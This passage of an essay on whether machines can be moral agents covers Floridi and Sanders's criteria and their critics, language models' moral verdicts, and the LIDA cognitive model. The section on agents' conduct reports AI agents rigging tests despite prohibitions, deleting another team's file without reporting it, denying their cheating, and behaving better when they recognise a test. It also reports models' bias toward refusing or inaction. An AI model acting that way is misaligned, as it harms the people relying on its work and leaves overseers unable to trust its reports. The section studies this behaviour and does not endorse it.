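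Then the observer opens the boxes and reads the operator's instructions. The rule turns out to have been the same all along: draw a bead from the right box, and adjust the beads afterwards. Only the contents of the boxes have changed, and those are part of the machine's state. At this level Menace is not adaptive and is again not an agent. (The paper isn't entirely consistent about this. It also remarks that a system whose rules are stored in its visible state may get adaptability from the other two criteria, which would seem to make Menace adaptive with its boxes open.)

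Floridi and Sanders think the tournament level is the right one for most modern software, because users cannot read the code. A spam filter that learns its owner's preferences is an agent at the owner's level, but not at the level of a programmer who can see how it learns.

The same ought to be true of people. If neuroscientists had a complete description of the nurse's brain, including fixed rules by which experience alters the connections between her neurons, she would fail the test of adaptability at that level of detail, just as Menace does. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether science could ever model a human being this way. But if it could, detailed knowledge of the brain would hinder anyone trying to recognise a moral agent by their criteria, because a person described in that detail would not meet them.

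### H, W and the patient

To move from agents to moral agents, Floridi and Sanders ask us to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital security camera. We can observe everything that bears on the three criteria and nothing else. Both carers record facts about the patient's health, make their own decisions, such as changing the room temperature, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H then kills the patient, and W cures her. One carer is a human and the other is a machine, but we cannot tell which is which from what we can observe at this level.

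Floridi and Sanders call an action *morally qualifiable* exactly when moral good or evil can result from it. A moral agent, on their definition, is any agent that can perform such actions, and nothing else is. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether something is a moral agent depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it.
2. The right level is one that records interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, because it includes human beings and leaves out earthquakes.
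3. Anything that meets those criteria at that level is an agent.
4. Any agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent.
5. Some machines meet the criteria and can cause moral good or evil.
6. So some machines are moral agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is hard to deny that machines can learn and can do people good or harm. But the phrase "moral good or evil" is a problem. A strain of bacteria on the same ward interacts with patients, changes without prompting and, over some weeks, evolves resistance to the antibiotics that doctors use against it. It also kills people. If "evil" just means serious harm, the strain is a moral agent. If it means harm that only a moral agent can do, the bacteria are excluded, but the definition is circular, and we can't use it to find out whether W is a moral agent.

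Floridi and Sanders would probably accept the bacteria, or something close to them, as moral agents, since they already accept companies, and animals that have no free will. But then "moral agent" means little more than "adaptive source of good or harm". It is useful to have a term for that, but most people mean much more when they wonder whether a machine could be a moral agent.

### Telling good agents from evil ones

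The definition covers H and W equally, although one of them killed the patient. To separate them, the paper adds a threshold. A *threshold function* *f* takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people agree in advance on a maximum, the *tolerance* *t*. An agent is good if

*f*(observables) ≤ *t*

at all times, and evil if any of its actions breaks the limit.

For a spam filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a filter that missorts 8 messages in 1,000 is good and one that missorts 12 is evil. Another of the paper's examples is a hospital thermostat that monitors patients' well-being, where *f* is the distance between their actual well-being and the well-being they want. Even Menace can be unethical. If a company sold it as the opponent in a computer game and it took too many games to stop losing, customers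 would find it too easy to beat and the product might fail.

This last example suggests how far the word "unethical" has moved from its usual meaning. The formula measures whether a system stays within a specification. Human beings set the tolerance using their own ethical judgement, and somebody also has to choose *f*. In the case of the nurse whose patient has secretly stopped taking his heart tablets, choosing *f* would mean deciding how much a breach of confidence counts against a risk of heart failure. The nurse already faces that question, and Floridi and Sanders do not offer a way to answer it. They say that for human beings such thresholds are usually only partly quantifiable, and that some form of consensus tends to determine them.

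### Four objections from inside the paper

Floridi and Sanders anticipate most later criticisms, including the objection that machines have no goals. Their reply, which seems right, is that we could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables and both H and W would still qualify, since plenty of software pursues goals.

Another objection is that a moral agent must intend its actions. Floridi and Sanders answer that nobody has privileged access to an agent's mental states, so we should judge by what we can observe. But we can also observe evidence of intentions. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug, investigators look at what she read beforehand, what she said to colleagues and whether she tried to hide the bottle. Floridi and Sanders could have included such evidence in their level of abstraction. They left it out because they think intentions matter only later, when we ask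 who deserves blame. That position is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the difficulty of observing mental states.

Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that machines are not free by saying that the agents in question are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This is the weakest of their replies. Menace is non-deterministic because somebody draws beads from a box without looking, and a random draw gives it no more control over its moves than a fixed rule would. Saying that it could have acted differently "had it chosen" assumes that it chooses, which is part of what the objector denies.

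Floridi and Sanders take most seriously the objection that machines cannot be responsible. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a piece of software, but they separate responsibility from accountability, which usually go together. An agent is *accountable* for something if it is the source of that thing and the thing can be judged morally good or bad. To be *responsible* as well, the agent needs the right intentional states. Oedipus tried hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, so on this view he was accountable for doing both but not responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that saves a life is the source of something good, although to the dog it is a game. Parents correct small children long before anyone would hold the children responsible.

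Floridi and Sanders propose that when software is accountable for harm in this sense, people should monitor and modify it, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup. These measures are not meant as punishment. They also think that separating accountability from responsibility spares people a pointless search for a guilty person when the harm resulted from many people's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that traditional accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. Those accounts are hard to apply to software that was written by several teams and altered by its own training.

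### The critics, and who gets to choose the level

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept Floridi and Sanders's method but use it to argue against their conclusion. A machine's designer, unlike its user, can see the table of rules that controls it and knows whether the machine can modify that table. If it can't, an observer at the designer's level can easily tell the machine from a human being. They conclude that such a machine is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the machine can rewrite the whole table, they think the designer keeps a strong share of the responsibility, because the designer decided to build and release a machine that could do so.

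This is a good reply to the story of H and W, which works only for an observer who doesn't know how either came about. It is a weaker reply to the split between accountability and responsibility, since Floridi also holds the makers of artificial agents responsible for what they create. Some philosophers go further than Grodzinsky and her colleagues and argue that a designed agent could never be responsible, because it resembles a manipulated person. Gudmunsen (2025) disputes this in *Designing responsible agents*.

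Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. On her view, the purpose of a system's behaviour comes from the people who designed it and those who use it. The system has no intentions of its own and is best understood as part of what those people do. Johnson and Floridi could agree on every fact about a hospital's software and still disagree about whether to call it an agent.

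Carissa Véliz objects in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms are functional versions of the zombies in philosophy of mind, which are imaginary creatures physically identical to conscious people but with no experience. Algorithms may do what moral agents do, but they feel nothing. In her view, understanding what it means to inflict pain requires knowing from experience what pain is. For a system without feelings, Véliz writes, values can at most be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. Such a system cannot really value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.

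Véliz concludes that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable. Floridi and Sanders could reply that they use both words in weaker senses, and to that extent the dispute is verbal. But if Véliz is right, a machine must be sentient to be a moral agent in the fuller sense, and anyone who wanted to build one would have to find out what sentience depends on. That could require studying the brain.

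The choice of level of abstraction largely decides in advance whether a machine counts as a moral agent. If the observables include nothing about experience or intention, a machine without either can qualify. Floridi and Sanders deny that the choice is arbitrary, because levels can be ranked by how well they serve a purpose, but the disagreement then becomes one about the purpose. A hospital that wants to stop a series of deaths needs to find the source quickly, whether that is a person, a program or a contaminated tap, and Floridi and Sanders's level suits that purpose reasonably well. A court that has to decide whom to punish needs to know about intentions. A machine could qualify for the hospital's purpose and not for the court's, and calling it a "moral agent" without specifying the purpose encourages people to assume that it qualifies for both.

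Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, also hold that agency can vary with the observer, and they point to the incentive this creates. A company that persuades the public that its model is an agent may be able to shift blame from its developers to an opaque neural network. Floridi and Sanders did not intend this, but their use of "accountable" could help such a company, because the word means roughly "answerable" in ordinary English and the company is unlikely to insist on the technical definition.

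### The criteria in 2025 and 2026

Floridi now writes more about agency than about moral agency. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that he has proposed the term "Artificial Agency" for something distinct from biological purpose, mechanical determinism and human intention. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's summary of one of his lectures, gives his central claim as being that AI has separated successful action from intelligence, so we should ask what kind of agent it is rather than argue about whether it really thinks.

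Other writers build on the three criteria. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) observes that they leave out goals, although people usually design artificial systems to achieve something, and adds a fourth condition, which it calls normativity. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, prefers a profile that rates systems by degree on several dimensions, including long-term planning and acting for reasons. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) draws on both approaches and notes that the systems planned for healthcare vary in how far they act without supervision. A profile of such systems is probably more informative than a yes-or-no answer about whether they are agents.

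Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also build on the criteria but conclude that current AI lacks even basic agency. They argue partly that language models depend on static data and cannot learn from experience. This is harder to maintain for the AI agents of 2026, since many of them keep notes between tasks and change their approach when something fails. The Menace example suggests that the question has no single answer. A user who works with such an agent for a month sees it adapt, but an engineer may know that the numbers inside the network stayed fixed and only the text going into it changed, so at the engineer's level it did not adapt. Formosa and colleagues also argue that these systems pursue objectives that other people gave them, but Floridi and Sanders never required an agent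 to set its own objectives.

There may be a simpler approach if the aim is mainly to decide how institutions should treat AI systems. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal agency from moral agency, so institutions can consider treating an AI system as a legal agent without first deciding that it is a moral one. Companies already have this kind of legal status, and they got it without anyone settling whether a company has a mind.

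Floridi and Sanders's account offers little help to a hospital that wants a machine to do the nurse's job. The criteria could confirm that the machine is a source of moral action, but H also met them and killed the patient. The threshold would identify a bad machine once somebody had worked out what to measure and how much error to allow, but it would not help anyone build a better one. Menace learned to play well only because the rules of noughts and crosses determine who has won, so the operator always knew which beads to remove.

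## Language models: moral judgement learned from text

A machine cannot learn the nurse's job the way Menace learned its game, because no rules determine whether she was right to tell the doctor about the tablets. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn instead from what people write and which answers people prefer. They can give a moral verdict on almost any situation that someone can put into words, which makes them the best practical test so far of whether a builder needs to know anything about neurons to reproduce moral judgement.

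### Training without a theory of the moral brain

A language model is a network containing billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Suppose one text contains the sentence "She had promised to keep his secret, so when she told the doctor he felt betrayed." Given the words up to "felt", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives "betrayed" 2 per cent, the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the model would give "betrayed" a slightly higher probability next time. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model predicts quite well how people react to broken promises, because predicting what people write requires it.

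A model with only this training continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn it into an assistant. Human trainers write example conversations for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Some developers add written principles, which the model uses during training to criticise and revise its answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

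None of these steps uses a theory of how the brain makes moral judgements, so a developer could carry out all of them without knowing any neuroscience.

Even if its builders use no neuroscience, a language model is trained on information about human moral cognition, because human brains produced the text. Court reports, novels and advice columns record millions of moral reactions, along with the details that provoked them. The people who compare the model's answers contribute more verdicts. Training then finds some algorithm that fits this sample of human verdicts. The success of language models would therefore show that a builder can use what brains produce without understanding how they produce it, but not that moral judgement is independent of brains.

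The models pick up some specific human patterns from text. *A moral Turing test* gave dilemmas from Greene's experiments to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The models reproduced the human tendency to accept a sacrifice more readily when the harm is impersonal. Greene had attributed this tendency to an emotional response to personal harm. GPT-3.5 presumably had no such response, but many of the people whose writing it learned from did. It may also have learned from discussions of the footbridge case, including Greene's, so this result is weak evidence of how a model would treat an unfamiliar dilemma.

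### How the verdicts compare

Barabadi and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, as one might expect of machines with no emotions if blunted emotion makes the ventromedial patients more utilitarian. Both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and rule-based answers to others, depending on the details. The study used 12 scenarios that 1,675 Persian-English bilinguals had answered in earlier studies. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to take his own son off a ventilator to save five COVID-19 patients.

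In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models were, if anything, further from the patients than ordinary people are. Their first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did. Where saving more lives meant breaking a moral rule, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people. Psychologists call this preference for harm through inaction *omission bias*.

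A second study, with 474 people, confirmed the omission bias and also found that most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Suppose someone asks whether a nurse should tell the doctor, and then asks whether she should keep the patient's secret. Anyone who says no to the first should say yes to the second. A model with a strong enough "no" bias says no to both, so its advice depends on how the question is worded. The third study, with 491 people, used dilemmas from everyday life and again found both biases in the models. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the human participants in that study showed neither bias.

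Omission bias could have come from human text, since people often show it too, but human text is a less likely source of the "no" bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training probably causes both biases. That is plausible, because advice against acting seldom alarms the people who rate a chatbot's answers. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies, and newer ones may not share these biases.

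Emotion in a story also affects models' moral judgements. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models by adding an emotion to a scenario and leaving the rest unchanged. Pride and fear moved a model's rating of the same act in opposite directions on a seven-point scale of acceptability, and ratings shifted more in smaller models than in larger ones. The paper suggests that the models learned associations between emotional words and moral verdicts from text. Emotion could therefore affect a model's judgement without the model having emotions, so we should be cautious about inferring from this effect that models judge as humans do.

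How well a model agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' verdicts on detailed real-life dilemmas with the full spread of human verdicts. The models matched human verdicts well where most people agreed, but failed to reproduce the division where people were split. Their justifications also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. People are most likely to want advice about the cases on which they disagree.

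Still, people like the advice language models give. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate advice but did not test whether it was right. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated answers to 50 dilemmas from the model GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times's ethics column. They rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

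These ratings measure how good advice seems to readers, most of whom are not experts on ethics. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that writing style explains much of why people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of undergraduates in a similar experiment. Style is a less convincing explanation of the result against Appiah, who writes very well. But even if the model won fairly, this would only show that it is better at giving moral advice people approve of, which is what training from human feedback is designed to produce.

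### Competence or a good imitation

A model might do well on all these comparisons by imitating moral reasoning from its training data. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas and colleagues, distinguishes competence from performance and calls this the *facsimile problem*. Trolley dilemmas are among the worst questions for testing whether a model is imitating, because so many people have published answers to them.

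*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises two further difficulties that Haas and colleagues describe. First, moral verdicts depend on many considerations at once, including some that aren't moral in themselves, such as what the patient's tablets are for. Second, a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without keeping consistently to any of them, so one user may get utilitarian answers and another strictly rule-based ones.

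One proposal combines adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, with confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. For the nursing machine, an adversarial tester might write a case that reads like a standard confidentiality problem, except that the "patient" is an actor in a training exercise. If the model still raises concerns about betraying his secret, it is probably matching a pattern. A confirmatory tester might raise the risk of heart failure in small steps to see whether the advice changes at a defensible point. Neither test requires examining the machine's internal workings or a brain.

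Most researchers haven't tested models this way. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that most check only whether a model's verdicts match human ones. Even that is hard to measure. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the labels on two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and the models' choices changed as well, although the labels are irrelevant to the moral question. Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not stand.

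Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, came closer to testing competence. They scored models on five abilities: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching a coherent verdict, and noticing when more information is needed. On standard test cases, six leading models generally did better than people without training in ethics. On new cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did worse than people without such training.

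Language models were therefore still weak in mid-2025 at picking out what matters, as the nurse must when she hears the passing remark about tablets. Models have improved a great deal since then, and they have probably improved at this too. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, written by a philosopher, says that the field has come remarkably far since 2022.

Some engineers try to supply the missing process themselves. In *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, Kim and Ahn (2026) had several language models work through a 20-step procedure in which one proposes a verdict and others look for principles and counterarguments. They based the procedure on Jean Piaget's psychology of how children revise their ideas and John Rawls's account of how to reconcile principles with particular judgements. They claim only that the procedure came from these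 sources, not that the system works as a human mind does. Over 500 runs of each version, the more elaborate versions gave better-justified advice, though language models did the scoring. Kim and Ahn aimed to ground the machine in human cognition, but they took nothing from neuroscience either.

### Comparing the inside of a model with a brain

Training might have led the models to a human-like process by accident, because the easiest way to predict what people write about morality could be to do something like what their brains do. Researchers can look for evidence of this by comparing the activity inside a model with brain scans.

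A common method starts with a set of scenarios, such as hitting a child, hitting a colleague and burning a flag. Researchers measure how much the model's internal activity differs between each pair of scenarios. They do the same for activity in a region of the brain and correlate the two sets of differences. If hitting a child and hitting a colleague produce similar activity in both systems, and burning a flag produces different activity in both, the correlation is high.

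*Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* applies this method to several mid-sized models and the categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty. The best match was between the models' middle layers and the posterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions more active in Greene's personal dilemmas. Activity in the same layers also predicted how wrong people judged various acts to be. The paper presents this as evidence of a "shared computational substrate", meaning that models and people use the same machinery for moral evaluation.

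The correlation shows that the two systems group the scenarios in similar ways, but they may do so by different steps, just as decimal and binary addition give the same totals. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* provides a clear example from outside morality. Researchers showed people photographs and gave a language model only written captions. The model's activity predicted activity in large parts of the viewers' visual systems. Both the model and the viewers' brains had information about what was in the photographs, although the model was not analysing patterns of light.

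A close match to brain activity can also hide an important failure. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* reports that models correlate with brain activity during reading but capture the effect of word order poorly. "The nurse deceived the patient" and "The patient deceived the nurse" contain the same words, and a moral judge that confused them would blame the wrong person. Today's models distinguish such sentences when they answer questions, so they must represent the difference somehow, but perhaps not in the way brains do.

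The system that best predicts brain activity is not necessarily the one most like a brain. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026), researchers had models and people rate three short animated films, moment by moment, for emotional tone and for how much they called for thinking about the characters' minds. They then used the ratings to predict viewers' brain activity. For one film, the models' ratings predicted activity in more regions than the human ratings did, even though the human raters' brains are more like the viewers' brains than the models are.

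Neuroscientists outside the study of morality are also divided over whether networks that predict brain activity will help to explain it. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reports an exchange on this question between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault. Several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that such networks will help.

If likeness to the brain mattered for moral judgement, training a model on brain data might improve its judgements. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used scans of people who had read about deliberate and accidental wrongs and rated how wrong each one was. They trained four models to predict the scans, to give the right verdicts on a standard set of everyday moral cases, or to do both. Their *brain score* was the correlation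 between predicted and recorded brain activity.

Adding the scans improved neither the verdicts nor the brain scores. The largest model's brain score was a correlation of 0.271 before any of this training and 0.273 after training on both scans and verdicts. Squaring that correlation shows that the model accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in brain activity. The models also predicted activity in visual areas just as well as in areas linked to morality, so even that 7 per cent may have had little to do with moral thought. This is the most direct attempt to use neural data to improve a language model's moral judgement, but it was small. The largest model had under a billion parameters, which was tiny even in 2024, and the scans came from a single experiment, so better data might help more.

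Researchers can learn more about how a model works by changing its internal activity than by only reading it, much as damage and magnetic stimulation reveal more about a brain than scans do. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how models respond when the same event is described in different moral terms. When a model had learned only to predict text, they could tell from its activity which description it had received, but changing that activity did not change its verdict. After the model was trained to follow instructions, the same activity did affect the verdict. So a network can contain information that researchers can easily read but the network does not use. The same may be true of some of the information researchers decode from brain scans.

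Tracing experiments of this kind have found moral distinctions that the models use. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate patterns of activity for different moral foundations in 14 models, and tested their role by strengthening or weakening them. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 models and six moral systems, including utilitarianism and an ethics of duty. Each system had its own pattern, but all the patterns fed into what looks like a common signal of approval, and one pattern could partly substitute for another. Dual-process theory, by contrast, attributes utilitarian and rule-based verdicts to two competing processes. The comparison is loose because the experiment tested explicit ethical theories rather than gut reactions, but the results do not support the idea that the models have developed the arrangement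 that dual-process theory describes in humans.

### From verdicts to conduct

Developers now connect language models to tools and have them carry out long tasks as *agents*, so researchers can compare the models' written moral judgements with their actions.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. On average across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4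 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

Ignorance of the rules explains only part of this. *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a student project, tested four models on a sorting task that was sometimes impossible. The models often rigged the tests to pass, even when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and often wrote that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failing. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked.

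This behaviour looks a lot like that of the patients with ventromedial damage, who can state the rules but don't follow them. But the cause is probably different. The patients lost an emotional signal that used to guide them, and their choices in the card game cost them money. The agents haven't lost any such signal, and cheating often gets them what their training rewarded. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that a model that learns from rewards can settle on a loophole if it also earns a high reward.

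The spread in cheating rates also counts against the analogy. If agents cheated because they lacked the feelings that hold people back, they should all cheat a great deal, since there is no good reason to think that GPT-6.2 Astra has such feelings and Gemini 3.8 Flash does not. Differences in training and ability more likely explain the spread. Some models may behave better partly because they recognise that they are being tested, so the true differences between models may be smaller than they look. Even so, Astra's low rate suggests that developers can bring a model's conduct closer to its judgement without building a substitute for the ventromedial cortex.

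It is also unclear whether the agents have the same kind of gap as the patients. When a patient says that lying is wrong and then lies, we assume that one person holds the belief and fails to act on it. For a language model, stating a moral rule is itself trained behaviour. Developers reward good answers to ethical questions in some parts of training and finished tasks in others, which may produce two largely unrelated habits. If so, teaching the nursing machine to discuss confidentiality more wisely might not improve its conduct on the ward. The hospital would have to train and test it on the work itself, including on nights when reporting the missed tablets means leaving another task unfinished.

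## Wallach, Franklin and Allen: moral decisions in a model of human cognition

*A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), by Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen, describes how LIDA, a model of the human mind from perception to action, could handle a moral decision. The paper starts from how people think, whereas language models later learned to give moral verdicts without anyone having to work out how people reach theirs. Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, had developed LIDA with his research group. Wallach worked on bioethics at Yale, and Allen, who also worked on the Moral Turing Test, was in Indiana University's cognitive science program.

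Wallach, Franklin and Allen claim that people make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms they use for other decisions. This agrees with the evidence that the brain has no moral module. It also suggests that builders could get a general mind working first and then find out how much they need to add for morality.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid machines

Wallach and Allen had earlier described two ways to build a moral machine. In a *top-down* approach, the builder chooses an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, or a set of rules, such as the Ten Commandments, and writes algorithms that apply it. In a *bottom-up* approach, the builder sets a goal or standard and lets the machine reach it by learning or simulated evolution, much as a child learns good behaviour from praise and correction.

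Suppose a top-down nursing machine has the rule "keep patients' confidences unless someone is in serious danger". To apply it, the machine has to know what heart tablets do, how likely this patient is to start taking them again, and how he would react if he learned that it had told the doctor. It also has to judge whether it knows enough to decide. Wallach and colleagues think that applying any ethical theory requires this kind of knowledge and judgment, which could take an unmanageable amount of computation.

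A bottom-up machine may handle more variety but learn the wrong things. For example, it can come to attach negative feelings to anyone outside its own group, which is how some prejudices form. Wallach and colleagues also thought the learning technology of 2010 was too limited for the job. They were right at the time, but the technology is much less limited now. They expected builders would eventually need *hybrids*, which learn flexible responses from experience and check them against explicit principles.

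They thought that a machine that deals with people would need more than good principles and the ability to reason from them. It would also need emotional intelligence, some understanding of what others believe and intend, and perhaps a form of consciousness. A nurse, for example, may learn more from a patient's face than from his answers, and her principles won't help if she doesn't notice his expression. In *Consciousness and Ethics*, Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011) allow that a machine with a narrow job might need few or none of these faculties. They turned to LIDA because existing models of general intelligence already included some of these faculties, at least in theory.

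### Global workspace theory

LIDA is based on *global workspace theory*, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. Baars describes the nervous system as many specialised processes that run at the same time, most of them unconsciously. Groups of these processes form coalitions and compete for attention. The winning coalition enters the "global workspace", and its information is broadcast to all the other processes. According to the theory, we are conscious of whatever is being broadcast. Baars compares consciousness to a bright spot on the stage of a dark theatre.

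The broadcast is useful because the process that picks up a piece of information often can't act on it. When a nurse hears that her patient has stopped taking his tablets, one process recognises the words, but other processes supply her memory of his diagnosis, her sense of his temper and her knowledge of how to reach the doctor. Broadcasting the remark lets each of these processes respond, without her brain having to work out beforehand which ones will be relevant.

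Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later turned the theory into a model of neurons. Wallach and colleagues think experiments support it well, though they accept it could still prove inadequate.

### One cycle of LIDA

LIDA grew out of IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors and corresponded with them by e-mail. The added L stands for "learning". A LIDA agent repeats a short cycle of sensing, attending and acting for as long as it runs. Suppose that LIDA controls the nursing machine, and that the patient has just mentioned his tablets. One cycle would then go roughly as follows:

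1. *Sensing.* Simple detectors pick out features of the incoming sound and images.
2. *Recognition.* The features activate nodes in perceptual memory, a network in which each node stands for something like an object, a category or a feeling. Nodes pass activation to their neighbours, and those above a threshold, such as "tablets" and "stopped", go forward to a workspace.
3. *Memory.* The contents of the workspace call up related events from two stores, one for the past few hours or day and one for the long term. The machine might retrieve the patient's admission for heart failure.
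4. *Understanding.* Small programs called *codelets* assemble all this into a model of the current situation. Each codelet builds one kind of structure. One of them might link the heart condition to the missed tablets.
5. *Competition.* Other codelets each watch the model for one kind of thing that deserves attention, and put together a coalition around what they find. The remark about the tablets may have to compete with a beeping monitor. The coalition with the most activation wins.
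6. *Broadcast.* The winning coalition's contents go to the whole system. All of LIDA's memories can learn from them, and new memories fade unless later cycles reinforce them.
7. *Choice of action.* Procedural memory contains templates, each with a context, an action and an expected result. Templates whose context fits the broadcast become candidates, and the system selects one, such as asking the patient why he stopped.

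A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, but Franklin's group thinks that people manage five to ten a second because the cycles overlap. At ten a second, a new cycle starts every 100 milliseconds, so about three are always in progress. Only the broadcast and the choice of action have to happen one at a time.

The brain studies did not explain how people recognise that a passing remark calls for a moral decision. In the model, this would happen in the fifth step. Wallach and colleagues imagine, in their 2011 paper, thousands of codelets that each search the situation for one morally relevant consideration. But nobody had designed any of these codelets, and the researchers did not know whether they would differ much from codelets that search for ordinary facts.

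Adding more codelets might not be enough to make a machine morally competent. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, argues that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share a "form of life" that machines lack. He concludes that machines are unlikely to become fully competent, but might still work in restricted areas of public morality where moral sensitivity matters less.

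### Feelings as nodes

All of LIDA's motivation comes from feelings. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory that is always positive or always negative, and the node's activation represents the feeling's current strength. For example, distress at running short of air and relief at the next breath are separate nodes. An *emotion* is a feeling with cognitive content, such as embarrassment at having said the wrong thing. Thirst is usually not an emotion because it lacks such content.

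The agent's values are the links between these nodes and everything else it can recognise. If the nursing machine has repeatedly seen patients collapse after they stopped taking their medicine, it will have a strong link between missed tablets and alarm.

Feelings influence what the agent attends to. If the remark about the tablets has an activation of 4 and the beeping monitor has 6, the machine turns to the monitor and the moral question may never come up. But if the remark is linked to a feeling of alarm with an activation of 3, their coalition has 7 and wins. Feelings in the broadcast also make an action more likely if they match the context in its template. Stronger feelings produce more learning until they become strong enough to interfere with it.

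Wallach and colleagues ask whether a signed number can count as a feeling, since a symbol with no bodily effects might not have a feeling's full influence on a decision. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues propose instead that a robot's moral values should arise from its own physiology and embodiment. For choosing actions, though, only a feeling's effects on attention, selection and learning matter, and a number can have all of those. Véliz and Floridi disagree about whether a machine needs more than that to be a moral agent.

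### The temptation to copy Photoshop

LIDA chooses most of its actions in a single cycle, but deliberation takes many. In the 2010 paper's example, your employer has bought an expensive licence for the image-editing program Photoshop, and you feel the urge to copy the program onto your computer at home. If you had often done this under a licence that allowed it, you would do it without much thought. But the situation is new, so none of your habits quite fits and you have to deliberate.

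The design is based on William James's 1890 description of decision-making as a contest between ideas that suggest an action, ideas against it and ideas in favor of it. In LIDA, a separate codelet brings each idea to attention.

First, the idea of copying the program wins the competition. In that cycle, the agent writes the proposal into the workspace and starts a timer. If nothing stops the timer before it runs out, the agent will copy the program. But the agent has associated copying with stealing, so it retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" from long-term memory in response to the proposal. A codelet forms a coalition around the thought "that would be stealing", and when this thought wins a later cycle, the timer stops and resets. The thought that the agent would use the program mostly for work then starts the timer again, and is followed by the objection that the agent would use it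 for its own projects too.

To keep this from going on forever, an idea loses some activation each time it wins, and the timer runs for a little less time after each restart. Franklin's group also planned a supervising process that would eventually end the argument, but had not built it.

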